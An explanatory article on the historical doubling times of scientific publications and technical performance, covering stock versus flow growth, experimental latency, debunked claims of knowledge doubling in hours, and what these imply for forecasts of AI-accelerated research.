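# Historical doubling times of scientific knowledge and limits on accelerating them

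## What a doubling time measures

A doubling time is how long a quantity takes to become twice as large when it grows by the same percentage every year. Historians of science and economists have used doubling times for decades to describe the scientific literature, the research workforce and the performance of machines, because all of these have grown roughly exponentially over long periods. Forecasters now also use them as a baseline for estimating how far the pace of discovery could rise if artificial intelligence multiplies the amount of research the world does.

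In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) expect that advanced AI will probably bring about a century's worth of scientific, intellectual and technological developments in less than ten years. By a century's worth, they mean everything the world would reach by 2125 if progress continued at roughly the rate of the past hundred years. They call this "a century in a decade" and argue for it with an economic model in which AI research labour comes to far exceed human research labour. Checking such a forecast against history requires defining both "rate" and the thing that is growing.

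### Growth rates, stocks and flows

Write g for the yearly growth rate, as a fraction, and k for the doubling time in years. After k years the quantity has grown by a factor of (1 + g) multiplied by itself k times, and that factor must equal 2. Taking logarithms gives the formula that Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, use for scientific publications:

k = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

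At 10 percent growth a year, 100 publications become 110 after one year and 121 after two. Because the increase gets larger each year, the total doubles in 7.3 years, rather than the ten it would take if 10 publications were added every year.

The stock is everything accumulated so far, and the flow is what a single year adds. If a field had published 1,000 papers by the end of last year and publishes 100 this year, its flow this year is 100 and its stock rises to 1,100. Bornmann and colleagues fit their growth curves to the stock. A stock of this kind never shrinks, because refuted papers and papers that nobody reads anymore count as much as any others.

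The distinction matters mainly when growth is not steady, because under steady exponential growth the flow is a fixed percentage of the stock and both double in the same time. If the field above stays at 100 papers a year, starting from a stock of 1,000, the stock doubles in ten years, but the next doubling takes twenty years and the one after that forty. The doubling time lengthens even though annual output never falls, so a lengthening doubling time does not by itself show that a field is producing less.

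The formula also applies only to quantities that can double, such as the number of transistors on a chip. A test score of 80 percent cannot double, and neither can a disease's survival rate once it is above 50 percent. Progress on such measures may be large and valuable even though it has no doubling time.

### Four things that people count

When people speak of the growth of "knowledge", they may have in mind papers, ideas, technical performance or research effort.

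Papers are the easiest to count. Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, reported that measures of both the literature and the manpower of science double every 10 to 15 years, but he thought the content of science grew more slowly. He observed that an author seems to find the step from a first paper to a second about as hard as the step from the 10th to the 20th, or from the 100th to the 200th. He therefore conjectured that content grows with the logarithm of the number of papers, much as the strength of a sensation follows the logarithm of the stimulus in experimental psychology. On that view, each doubling of the literature adds the same amount of content, so if the literature doubles at regular intervals, content grows by the same amount every year.

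Most people care about the growth of ideas, but ideas have no agreed unit. Some researchers have tried to build one. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* plots the growth of papers beside a separate curve for the "cognitive extent" of science, meaning the range of concepts the literature covers. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) computes an index from citation networks. The index measures knowledge as the reduction in a network's uncertainty after accounting for how its papers descend from one another. By this index, knowledge grew almost linearly while the number of papers grew exponentially, as Price's conjecture would suggest. This agreement is only weak evidence so far. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their index is new and not widely accepted, and it uses only the pattern of citations, not what the papers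 contain.

Economists instead mostly infer ideas from their effects. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for instance, express technological progress as growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital does not explain.

Technical performance means what a device or method can do, such as how many transistors fit on a chip or how much light a lamp gives per watt. The units are clear, but each applies to one technology, so transistor counts and crop yields cannot be added together.

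Research effort is an input, the amount of research work that people or AI systems do in a year. A headcount of scientists measures only part of it because, as the OECD points out, research budgets also pay for equipment and materials. Economists therefore often start from research spending and adjust it for rising wages or prices.

These four need not move together. If scientists split the same findings across more papers, the number of papers can double without the number of ideas doubling. A single idea can raise one technology's performance a hundredfold without improving related technologies. The relationship between effort and results can also weaken. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom and colleagues, expresses the growth rate of an economy or a technology as the product of the effective number of researchers and their research productivity, meaning percentage growth per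 unit of effort. If productivity falls as fast as effort rises, growth stays constant. In the paper's best-known example, the density of computer chips kept doubling about every two years, while the number of researchers needed to sustain that rate rose more than 18-fold from the early 1970s.

In the default case of MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, research effort also grows faster than technology. Effort grows by 4 percent a year and doubles every 18 years, while technology grows by 1.25 percent a year and doubles every 56. Using the doubling time of research effort as the doubling time of technology would therefore give a figure about three times too short. Similarly, a forecaster who hears that AI has doubled research effort can't conclude from this that anything else has doubled.

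### Two meanings of "ten times faster"

For example, Bornmann and colleagues estimate that the stock of scientific publications has grown by 4.10 percent a year over the long run. The formula converts this rate to a doubling time of 17.3 years. At that rate, the stock doubles almost six times in a century, growing about 56-fold.

Now fit the same 56-fold growth into ten years. The doubling time has to shrink to a tenth of its old value, 1.73 years, and the yearly growth rate has to rise to about 49 percent. (Multiplying 4.10 percent by ten gives only 41 percent, which would yield a 31-fold increase over the decade. With yearly percentages this large, compounding makes the difference between 41 and 49 matter.)

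But "ten times faster" could also describe the flow, meaning the number of new papers added each year. Suppose AI raises that number to ten times today's level and holds it there. Each year then adds 41 percent of the original stock, and ten years add 410 percent, so the stock ends at about five times its starting size. On the old path it would have reached that size in roughly 40 years. This is a large acceleration, but it falls far short of a century's growth because yearly additions also grow on the old path. They would pass ten times today's level after 57 years and reach 56 times that level after a hundred.

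The difference between the two meanings depends on the quantity's initial growth rate. The table repeats the calculation for technology, which grows at 1.25 percent a year in MacAskill and Moorhouse's default case.

| | Publications, 4.10% a year | Technology, 1.25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time at the historical rate | 17.3 years | 56 years |
| Growth over a century | 56-fold | 3.5-fold |
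| Yearly growth that fits the century into ten years | 49% | 13% |
| Doubling time at that pace | 1.73 years | 5.6 years |
| Stock after ten years at ten times today's additions | 5.1-fold | 2.25-fold |
| Ordinary growth to which this corresponds | about 41 years | about 65 years |

For a quantity that grows linearly, the gap disappears. If a field would otherwise make one major discovery a year, making ten a year for ten years produces the hundred discoveries of the coming century. This is why it matters whether Price's conjecture is right. If real knowledge grows linearly, "ten times faster" can mean a constant tenfold rate of discovery and still deliver a century of progress in a decade, but if it grows exponentially, the rate itself must keep rising steeply throughout the ten years.

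Forecasters have used both meanings. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the growth rate. In their model, a century of progress in a decade requires technology to grow at ten times its default percentage rate. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the flow in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what powerful AI could achieve. He estimates that biology makes perhaps one major discovery a year of the kind that opens up a field, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He guesses that AI could "at least 10x the rate of these discoveries" and so deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. This assumes that discoveries would otherwise have kept arriving at about one a year. If their number would have grown along with the rest of science, ten times today's rate would produce less progress than he says.

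Some forecasts of faster progress don't specify whether the flow or the growth rate would rise. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed AI researchers about an argument that a feedback loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" within five years. Two respondents could give the same probability while one pictured ten times as many inventions a year and the other a tenfold growth rate. Such a forecast can be tested only if its author names the quantity and states whether its flow or its growth rate will rise tenfold.

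### Throughput, latency and serial dependence

Everything so far concerns how fast a total grows. In many fields, experiments might limit that growth, and experiments have two speeds that are easy to confuse.

Suppose a microbiologist wants to find a nutrient broth in which a hard-to-grow strain of bacteria will thrive. She mixes a recipe, adds the bacteria, puts it in the incubator and checks it the next day. The time from the start of an experiment to its result is its latency, which here is one day. The number of experiments she completes per unit of time is her throughput. A common type of plastic plate has 96 small wells, each of which can hold a different recipe, so one plate gives her a throughput of 96 experiments a day. Ten plates raise her throughput to 960 a day, but the latency is still one day because running more experiments at once doesn't make the bacteria divide faster.

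*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), which concerns AI agents that run machine-learning experiments, expresses throughput as the number of parallel workers, times an efficiency factor between 0 and 1, divided by the time one trial takes. That time includes waiting in a queue, running the experiment and logging the result. Throughput can therefore rise because more experiments run in parallel or because each one takes less time, and which of these happened cannot be determined from the throughput figure alone.

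*Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (2023) proposes measuring the efficiency of a colour-mixing robot by "time per color", the total running time divided by the number of samples. It reports four minutes when the robot makes one sample at a time. If the robot made eight at once in the same four minutes, the measure would misleadingly fall to thirty seconds, even though each sample would still take four minutes. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) therefore says that laboratories reporting throughput should also state how long a batch takes and how many devices ran in parallel.

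Latency matters mainly when researchers cannot start every experiment at once. Often they cannot, because they need one result before they can choose or begin the next step, a constraint called serial dependence. Suppose the broth requires twelve choices in order, each among four options, and the best option at each step depends on the earlier choices. Using four wells a day, the microbiologist settles one choice a day and finishes in twelve days.

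She can finish sooner by testing ahead. Three successive choices have 64 possible combinations, which fit on a 96-well plate, so she can settle three choices a day and finish in four days. The speed-up factor, the old time divided by the new, is 3, but she uses 16 times as many wells a day. Four choices have 256 combinations. With ten plates she can test all of those and finish in three days, but a fifth choice would need 1,024 wells and she has 960. Settling all twelve choices in one day would take nearly 17 million wells. Testing more combinations at once can therefore replace testing in sequence, but each added choice quadruples the number of wells. It also works only when she can list the options beforehand, which she can't do when the next question comes from a surprising result.

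Faster thinking is limited in the same way. If the microbiologist tests one choice at a time and spends a day studying each result before she sets up the next test, the project takes 24 days. Software that studies each result in a second cuts this to the twelve days the experiments take, and making the software a thousand times faster barely changes the total. To shorten the project further, the software would have to propose better experiments, so that fewer rounds were needed, or find a way to read each result in less than a day.

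How much of science works this way is an empirical question. Amodei uses the term "serial dependence" for cases where one discovery supplies the tools or knowledge for another. He thinks many, perhaps most, major discoveries in biology are independent and could proceed in parallel. But he acknowledges that culturing cells can take days or weeks, with no obvious way to speed it up. Experiment times and serial dependence are his reasons for doubting that a century of biology could fit into one year.

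These limits affect growth rates and flows differently. Running more experiments in parallel can raise the flow of results almost at once, but it is not enough to sustain a doubling time of 1.73 years wherever each doubling builds on the results of the last. Three five-year patient studies can run one after another within the historical doubling time of 17.3 years. With a doubling time of 1.73 years, the stock would have to double twice through other work before the first study reported.

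## Growth in the number of scientific papers

Derek de Solla Price, a British physicist turned historian of science, began the practice of giving science a doubling time. In 1947, while storing a set of the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* at home, he stacked the volumes by decade and noticed that their number doubled about every 15 years, according to a Hong Kong Baptist University page about him. By 1961, according to *The Science of Impact*, he had counted journals, the scientists who wrote for them and the abstracts in several fields, and found the same exponential curve each time.

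### Price's curves and his forecast of saturation

Price (1951) reported his first counts of scientific papers in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*. He found that the running total of abstracts published since January 1900 in *Physics Abstracts*, a journal that summarises new physics papers, grew almost perfectly exponentially between the two world wars. He also counted papers on determinants and matrices, a branch of algebra. This literature started from about one paper in 1760 and doubled every 11.8 years until 1880. After that, mathematicians added roughly the same number of papers each year.

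Price concluded that a doubling time of ten or eleven years was typical of exponential growth, but that a specialised field stops growing exponentially once the research front has moved elsewhere. He supposed that a field's yearly output is proportional to the number of people working in it. If so, his curves reflected recruitment more than the speed of discovery. He also noticed that sudden advances by outstanding individuals had no visible effect on the curves.

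Price's best-known graph shows the number of scientific journals rising tenfold every 50 years since 1665. Goodstein (1994), in *The Big Crunch*, extended the line and got a million journals by 2000, when the real number was about 40,000. Price had plotted all journals founded, including those that later closed, as Lehigh University's *Number of Journals* points out. Mabe (2003), in *The growth and number of journals*, counted only refereed journals that were still publishing and found 14,694 in 2001. By his count, the number had doubled every 20 years, and grew faster for a time after the Second World War. But he reconstructed the past from journals that still exist, so his early totals are too low and his growth rate is, if anything, too high.

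Price's figures aren't quite consistent either. In 1965 he put growth at about 7 percent a year, with a doubling every 10 to 15 years and a tenfold increase every half century. But 7 percent a year gives a doubling time of 10.2 years and nearly 30-fold growth in 50 years. Tenfold growth in 50 years needs only 4.7 percent a year, which means doubling every 15 years. Over three centuries, 4.7 percent growth produces the millionfold increase that Price reported, whereas 7 percent would produce an increase of about 650 million times.

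Price did not expect this growth to last. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he wrote that another hundredfold increase would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population" (quoted in Today in Science History). He expected a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens as it approaches a ceiling. Two years later, he suggested that growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and parts of Europe had been falling behind the old trend since about 1950. He expected the transition to take about three doubling times, which put the "virtual breakdown" of free growth between 1980 and 1995. He allowed that developing countries might keep the world total on its old path.

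### Four databases and four periods

The 17.3-year doubling time comes from *Growth rates of modern science*, a 2021 journal article by Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz that also tested Price's forecast. They used publication counts up to 2018 from four databases. Web of Science is the most selective and starts in 1900. Scopus is broader and starts in 1861. Microsoft Academic, which collected its records through the search engine Bing, starts in 1800. Dimensions tries to include as many publications as possible and starts in 1665.

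For each database, the researchers computed the running total of publications and took its logarithm. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth is a straight line, and a steeper line means faster growth. They then used segmented regression, which joins several straight lines end to end and estimates their slopes and the years when the slope changes. Each database could have its own starting level and slopes, and the reported rates are averages across the four. Where a database did not reach back far enough, they filled the gap with estimates based on the others. Only Dimensions has actual data from before 1800.

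Four segments described the whole literature well, and a fifth barely improved the fit. The last column of the table is calculated from the standard errors in the supplement to *Growth rates of modern science*.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | 95% range for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years | 17 to 49 years |
| 1809–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years | 11 to 14 years |
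| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years | 15 to 24 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years | 13 to 16 years |

Bornmann and colleagues link the periods to early modern science, the industrial revolution, an age of depressions and world wars, and the post-war expansion. The match is plausible, but they did not test what caused the changes. For forecasting the coming decades, the doubling time of 14.0 years since 1952 is a better baseline than the 17.3-year average, which gives Newton's era as much weight as the era of the research university.

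The model is less reliable for short periods with few papers. For the physical and technical sciences, it estimates that the literature grew by 25 percent a year between 1793 and 1809. It also estimates that the cumulative number of papers fell between 1936 and 1943, which is impossible, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero growth. The postwar estimates look more ordinary, with doubling times of 11.9 years for the physical and technical sciences and 14.8 years for the life sciences.

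Bornmann and colleagues tested for saturation by comparing an exponential curve with a logistic one. They used the Bayesian information criterion, which is lower for curves that fit more closely and have fewer parameters. For all publications, the exponential curve scored 2,019 and the logistic curve 2,206, so they rejected logistic growth.

That result is weaker than it sounds. In the physical and technical sciences, the logistic curve scored slightly better, at 3,331 against 3,346 (lower is better). But both were single curves fitted to some 350 years of data, and the model with four exponential segments fit far better, with a score of −550. Nobody checked whether growth was starting to slow within the last segment. A slowdown also takes time to show up in a running total. If the world's annual output had stopped growing in 2008, the total would still have been rising by more than 3 percent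 a year in 2018.

The better evidence against Price is that growth averaged 5 percent a year for more than six decades after he thought the slowdown had begun. Wagner and Kim, in *The Price of Big Science*, likewise found publications still growing exponentially. The literature also kept growing in Britain, one of the leading scientific countries. This matters because Price could be read as expecting trouble in those countries while leaving room for the world total to keep growing. Britain's running total in Dimensions grew by 8.65 percent a year from 1959 to 1983 and by 6.42 percent a year from then until 2016. Growth slowed, but the total was still doubling every 11 years long after the date of the predicted breakdown.

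### Why the estimates run from 9 to 24 years

In 2014, *Nature*'s news blog covered a study by Bornmann and Mutz under the headline "Global scientific output doubles every nine years". They published the paper, also called *Growth rates of modern science*, in 2015. It gives two very different doubling times for recent decades.

Bornmann and Mutz counted the papers that Web of Science recorded for each year from 1980 to 2012, about 38.5 million in all. Annual output grew by 2.96 percent a year, doubling every 23.7 years. They also sorted the 756 million references in those papers by the publication year of the work cited, going back to 1650. The number of references grew by less than half a percent a year until about 1750, by 2.35 percent until the 1920s, and by 8.13 percent from then until 2000, a doubling time of 8.9 years. When they used only the references in papers from 2012, recent growth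 was 9.2 percent.

References reach back to centuries that most databases do not cover, but counting them weights each paper by how often it is cited and leaves out papers that nobody cites. Scientists also prefer to cite recent work, which makes growth look faster than it is. Suppose that the number of papers grows by 3 percent a year, and that each additional year of age makes a paper 5 percent less likely to be cited. Among the references in this year's papers, each publication year will then appear 8.4 percent more often than the year before it (1.03 divided by 0.95).

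Bornmann and Mutz accept that this ageing effect exaggerates growth. They also think that Web of Science misses much of the literature, so the true rate probably lies between their two figures. The 14-year doubling time from the later study, which used four databases, is consistent with that view.

Database counts can understate or overstate growth in the literature. Larsen and von Ins (2010) compared several databases for 1907 to 2007 and found that the Science Citation Index, the core of Web of Science, was covering a shrinking share of the literature, which makes growth look too slow. Its coverage was especially poor in fast-growing fields such as computer science and engineering. Counts also rise when a database's owner adds journals that already existed, which makes growth look too fast. Michels and Schmoch, cited by Bornmann and Mutz, separated these additions from actual growth for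 2000 to 2008. The number of articles in Web of Science rose by 34 percent, but new journals and growth within existing ones accounted for only 17 percentage points. A 34 percent rise implies a doubling time of 19 years, compared with 35 years for a 17 percent rise.

The choice between annual output and a running total can matter just as much. *Do younger Sleeping Beauties prefer a technological prince?*, a study of papers that go unnoticed for years, lists how many papers Web of Science recorded each year in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science. The number rose from 287,117 in 1990 to 564,709 in 2008, doubling in about 18 years. A running total that starts in 1990 reaches 4.0 million in 2000 and 8.0 million in 2008, so it doubles in eight years, while annual output rose by only 36 percent over the same period. Most of the difference arises because the running total leaves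 out everything published before 1990.

PubMed, the main database of medical papers, also provides a long annual series. It recorded just over 110,000 publications for 1957 and more than 760,000 for 2007, according to *The Dynamic Interest in Topics within the Biomedical Scientific Community*.

| What the source counted | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| References, by year of the cited work (Bornmann and Mutz) | 1926–2000 | 8.9 years |
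| Running total in four databases (Bornmann and colleagues) | 1952–2018 | 14.0 years |
| Annual papers in PubMed (*The Dynamic Interest in Topics*) | 1957–2007 | about 18 years |
| Annual papers in four physical and technical fields (*Do younger Sleeping Beauties*) | 1990–2008 | about 18 years |
| Refereed journals still publishing (Mabe) | 1665–2001 | 20 years |
| Annual papers in Web of Science (Bornmann and Mutz) | 1980–2012 | 23.7 years |

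Modern estimates of the doubling time range from about 14 to 24 years, excluding those based on cited references. Any single figure from that range should come with its database and period.

### What a larger literature contains

The scientific literature can grow because each scientist writes more or because there are more scientists. Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers' Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, tried to separate these causes. They selected authors with three initials from Web of Science, because such authors are easier to distinguish, and followed the first fifteen years of each career. The final sample contained 760,323 papers by 41,427 authors in North America, western Europe, Australia and New Zealand.

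The number of papers per author rose in the decades before about 2013, but so did the number of co-authors. If credit for each paper is divided equally among its authors, someone who co-writes ten papers with five authors each has contributed the equivalent of two. Counted this way, output per scientist did not increase in a century, and in most disciplines it fell. The growth of the literature up to about 2013 therefore mostly reflects growth in the number of scientists, as Price supposed in 1951, and its doubling time is closer to a measure of research effort than of results.

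*The strain on scientific publishing* (Hanson, Barreiro and colleagues, 2024) found that Web of Science and Scopus indexed about 47 percent more articles in 2022 than in 2016, while the number of working scientists grew little, if at all. The paper links this growth to publishers that charge a fee for each article and have multiplied their special issues.

According to The New York Review of Books, Price also estimated that very good scientific work doubled every twenty years, more slowly than science as a whole. This would follow if most of the growth were in less important papers.

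In *Quantifying the cognitive extent of science*, Milojević (2015) counted the distinct phrases in the titles of equal-sized batches of articles from different years, drawn from 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine. Because the batches are the same size, more phrases mean more topics, however many papers the world published that year. The periods when the range of topics widened did not match the periods when output grew fastest, which supports the claim that papers and topics do not grow in step. Later reviewers have described the widening as roughly linear, and many people cite the study as evidence for a stronger claim, that ideas grow linearly while papers grow exponentially. The counts don't establish this, because they measure how varied research was in one year, not how much people had learned by then, and a new name for an old idea counts as a new topic.

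The most widely discussed attempt to measure content is *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), by Park, Leahey and Funk. Their measure, the CD index, looks at the later papers that cite a given paper or its references. If the paper made earlier work obsolete, later authors should cite it alone. If it built on that work, they should cite both. In its simplest form, the index is

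CD = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, b the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and c the number that cite only the references. Take ten later papers, six of which cite the paper alone, two cite both and two cite only its references. The index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. The highest possible value is 1 and the lowest is −1.

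Park, Leahey and Funk calculated the CD index, a measure of disruptiveness, for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, using citations from the first five years after publication. Between 1945 and 2010, the average for papers fell by more than 90 percent in every broad field, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant from year to year. The average fell because the number of other papers grew. If the index measures what it is meant to, science kept producing breakthroughs at a steady rate while the total number of papers grew rapidly.

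Critics question the index more than the calculations based on it. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) noted that a paper with no recorded references scores 1 because b and c are both zero. Many such papers do have references that are missing from the database, and these gaps are more common in older records. Holst and colleagues found that most of the decline disappears when these papers are excluded. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) argued in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* that the growing length of reference lists lowers the index even if science has not changed, because a later paper with more references is more likely to cite both a work and one of its sources by chance.

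Park, Leahey and Funk partly anticipated this in their original paper, where they compared the real citation network with randomly rewired versions and still found a decline. In a 2025 reply to Holst and colleagues, they reanalysed the critics' preferred data without the papers that lack references, and again found a statistically significant fall. Some decline therefore seems likely, but a fall of 90 percent or more looks uncertain. These results do not give a doubling time for ideas or settle whether the number of papers is itself slowing some fields.

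### Claims that knowledge doubles in days or hours

Popular accounts often treat counts of papers as counts of knowledge. For example, PRI's *The Half-Life of Facts* (2012) says Price concluded that "all scientific knowledge" had grown by 4.7 percent a year since the 17th century, but that figure is the growth rate of his journal curve. Other claims about the growth of knowledge are not based on any such count.

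The most extreme claim is that human knowledge doubles every 12 hours, or soon will. People credit it to the American inventor Buckminster Fuller or to the computer company IBM. Its usual form comes from a 2013 article by David Russell Schilling on the website Industry Tap. Schilling credited Fuller with a "knowledge doubling curve", on which knowledge doubled every century until 1900 and every 25 years by the end of the Second World War. He added that, according to IBM, the spread of internet-connected devices would bring the doubling time down to 12 hours. Fuller, who died in 1983, had nothing to do with the 12-hour figure.

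IBM's 2006 white paper *The toxic terabyte* projected that within four years the world's "information base" would be doubling every 11 hours. The paper was about what it costs businesses to store too much data, which includes duplicate files and old e-mails that aren't knowledge.

The projection is impossible even as a claim about data. If data doubled every 12 hours, or 730 times a year, a single bit would grow in about 133 days to more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10^80).

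In the journal article *Challenges and Opportunities Facing Medical Education*, Peter Densen (2011), a physician at the University of Iowa, wrote that the doubling time of medical knowledge was 50 years in 1950, 7 years in 1980 and 3.5 years in 2010. He projected that it would be 73 days in 2020. He did not explain how these doubling times were measured, and hundreds of later articles and talks have repeated the 73-day projection as a finding.

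Knowledge that doubled every 73 days would grow 32-fold in one year and 1,024-fold in two. PubMed held about 30 million records at the start of 2020. At that rate it would have held nearly a billion by the end of the year, but it gained roughly 1.5 million, or 5 percent. The 73-day figure is also inconsistent with Densen's own passage. He expected students graduating in 2020 to see four doublings during their training, but at 73 days each, four doublings would take less than ten months. The 3.5-year doubling time given for 2010 is already about a fifth of the doubling time of PubMed's annual output. Scans and gene sequences do accumulate faster than papers, but a doubling time based on them would measure the growth of data rather than knowledge.

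### Papers written with language models

The latest counts show the literature still growing at about its post-war rate. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an account by the editor-in-chief of a pharmacology journal, reports that the number of articles indexed each year by Web of Science and Scopus rose 50 percent between 2016 and 2024, to more than 2.8 million, a doubling time of just under 14 years. Hanson and colleagues found nearly the same increase by 2022, which would mean a doubling time of 11 years, so either the two counts differ or output hardly grew between 2022 and 2024. Dimensions, which has broader coverage, lists about 6 million publications a year.

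Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, scientists have had software that can draft and polish papers. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, estimated that at least 13.5 percent of PubMed abstracts from 2024 had been processed with a language model. They tracked words that suddenly became common, such as "delves", and compared their frequency with the earlier trend. Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, put the share in computer science as high as 22 percent by September 2024. Neither estimate shows that language models have increased the number of papers, since many scientists use the models only to correct their English.

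In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues analysed 2.1 million preprints, papers that authors post online before peer review, from three large repositories. They identified authors whose abstracts began to show signs of language model use and compared their later output with that of similar authors whose abstracts did not. The adopters posted about a third more papers on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, and over 50 percent more on the repositories for biology and social science. The gains were largest for researchers who are less likely to be native speakers of English. The study was observational, and scientists who were about to become more productive anyway may have been quicker to adopt the tools.

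If the effect is real and every scientist's output rises by a third, the number of papers published each year would rise by as much as it would in about six years of ordinary growth at 5 percent a year. Growth would then return to its old rate unless the tools kept improving or scientists kept finding new uses for them.

The extra papers also seem to be worse on average. Before language models, elaborate prose was a weak sign of a good paper. Kusumegi and colleagues found the opposite in papers written with a model's help, where those with more complex writing were less likely to pass peer review. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) documented an extreme case in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, which counts papers that link a single factor to a single disease using NHANES, a public survey of Americans' health. Researchers published about four of these a year from 2014 to 2021, and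 190 in roughly the first ten months of 2024. Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools and paper mills, companies that sell ready-made articles, account for much of the increase, but could not prove it for individual papers.

Machine learning has seen some of the steepest growth. The 2026 edition of ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, drew 19,490 submissions, up from about 11,600 the year before. Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, classed about 1 percent of the 2026 submissions as entirely machine-written and another 9 percent as more than half machine-written. Entirely machine-written papers therefore account for very little of the rise, though lighter use of AI for writing and coding may account for more. In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review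 elsewhere, because language models had made them so quick to produce.

For most of the twentieth century, the number of papers was a fair proxy for the number of people doing research, because the time a scientist needed to write a paper stayed about the same. Writing a paper now takes less time, so the proxy is no longer reliable. If the doubling time of the literature drops to ten years or five over the next decade, faster writing alone could account for the drop, without any increase in experiments or discoveries.

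## Growth in what technologies can do

Records of technical performance don't have this weakness, because publishing more papers about solar panels doesn't by itself lower their price. Many of these records are long enough to calculate doubling times, which range from less than a year to several decades.

The best-known example is Moore's law, the prediction by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, or grow by about 41 percent a year. The prediction held for decades, but only because chipmakers employed more and more researchers. People now use the name for any technology whose cost falls, or whose performance rises, by a steady percentage each year.

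### Fast and slow technologies

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses cost records for 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database. Costs fell by a statistically significant amount for 53 of them. When the cost of a given performance halves, performance per dollar doubles, so the halving times in the table are also doubling times. Each equals ln 2 divided by the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost, which Farmer and Lafond report. The times for the slowest technologies are rough because the published rates have only two decimal places.

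| Technology | Years of data | Yearly fall in log cost | Halving time of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 0.84 | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 20 | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Transistors | 38 | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 37 | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Laser diodes | 13 | 0.36 | 23 months |
| Polyester fibre | 13 | 0.12 | 6 years |
| Solar modules | 34 | 0.10 | 7 years |
| Black-and-white televisions | 22 | 0.07 | 10 years |
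| Wind turbines, Denmark | 20 | 0.04 | 17 years |
| Milk, United States | 79 | 0.02 | 35 years |

The first five rows list the only technologies among the 53 whose cost halved in less than two years. The other 48 all took more than five years, and the median was about ten. Computing is therefore a poor guide to technology in general.

Even the median probably overstates how fast technologies improve. Farmer and Lafond used whatever records they could find and dropped the 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement, including crude oil, American corn and nuclear electricity. After inflation, coal costs about as much today as it did in 1890, and nuclear power has become two or three times more expensive. About three-quarters of the remaining 53 technologies are chemicals and metals, and many of those series stop around 1972, when the book they come from was published. On the other hand,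 cost records leave out improvements in quality, such as those in televisions, which became much better as their prices fell.

Christopher Magee, an engineer at MIT, and his colleagues measured performance more directly, compiling records of 71 metrics in 28 domains of technology, mostly per dollar or per unit of volume. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) reports that an exponential curve fits these records well. For example, data transfer over wireless links improved by about 26 percent a year between 1946 and 2009, doubling roughly every three years.

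Batteries have improved at a middling pace. The price of lithium-ion cells fell by about 97 percent between 1991 and 2018, halving roughly every five years. Engines have improved far more slowly. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 turned 1 percent or less of its fuel's energy into useful work, and the best gas-fired power plants now turn more than 60 percent into electricity. Efficiency has therefore doubled six or seven times in three centuries, or about once every 50 years. It cannot double again, because no engine can be more than 100 percent efficient.

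### Why the rates differ

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, offer an explanation in which inventors make new ideas by combining old ones, so the pool of usable ideas grows exponentially. In their model, technologies differ in how easily they can use these ideas.

One obstacle is the number of components that interact. An engineer who makes a jet engine burn hotter must also find turbine blades that survive the heat. Suppose a change has an even chance of suiting each component it affects. A change that affects two components then works one time in four, and one that affects six works one time in 64.

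Technologies also differ in how much performance responds to a given change in design. Shrinking a transistor makes it cheaper and faster at the same time, and it also reduces the power it uses. Few other products get better in so many ways just by getting smaller. Basnet and Magee combine the two effects in a simple formula:

rate of improvement = (A / d) × growth rate of ideas

Here A measures how strongly performance responds to design changes, and d measures how many components interact. Doubling d halves the rate. The formula would explain why chips improve quickly and engines slowly, but a proper test would need independent measurements of A and d for many technologies.

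According to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017), Benson and Magee found that the age of a domain's patents and how often later patents cite them account for about 76 percent of the variation in improvement rates across the 28 domains. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Singh, Triulzi and Magee used a related method, based on how central each domain's patents are in the citation network, to estimate rates for domains that together contain 97 percent of US patents. The slowest domain, mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, improves by an estimated 1.9 percent a year, so its performance doubles in 37 years. The fastest, network management software, improves by an estimated 228.8 percent a year and doubles in about seven months. Most of the fastest domains are software.

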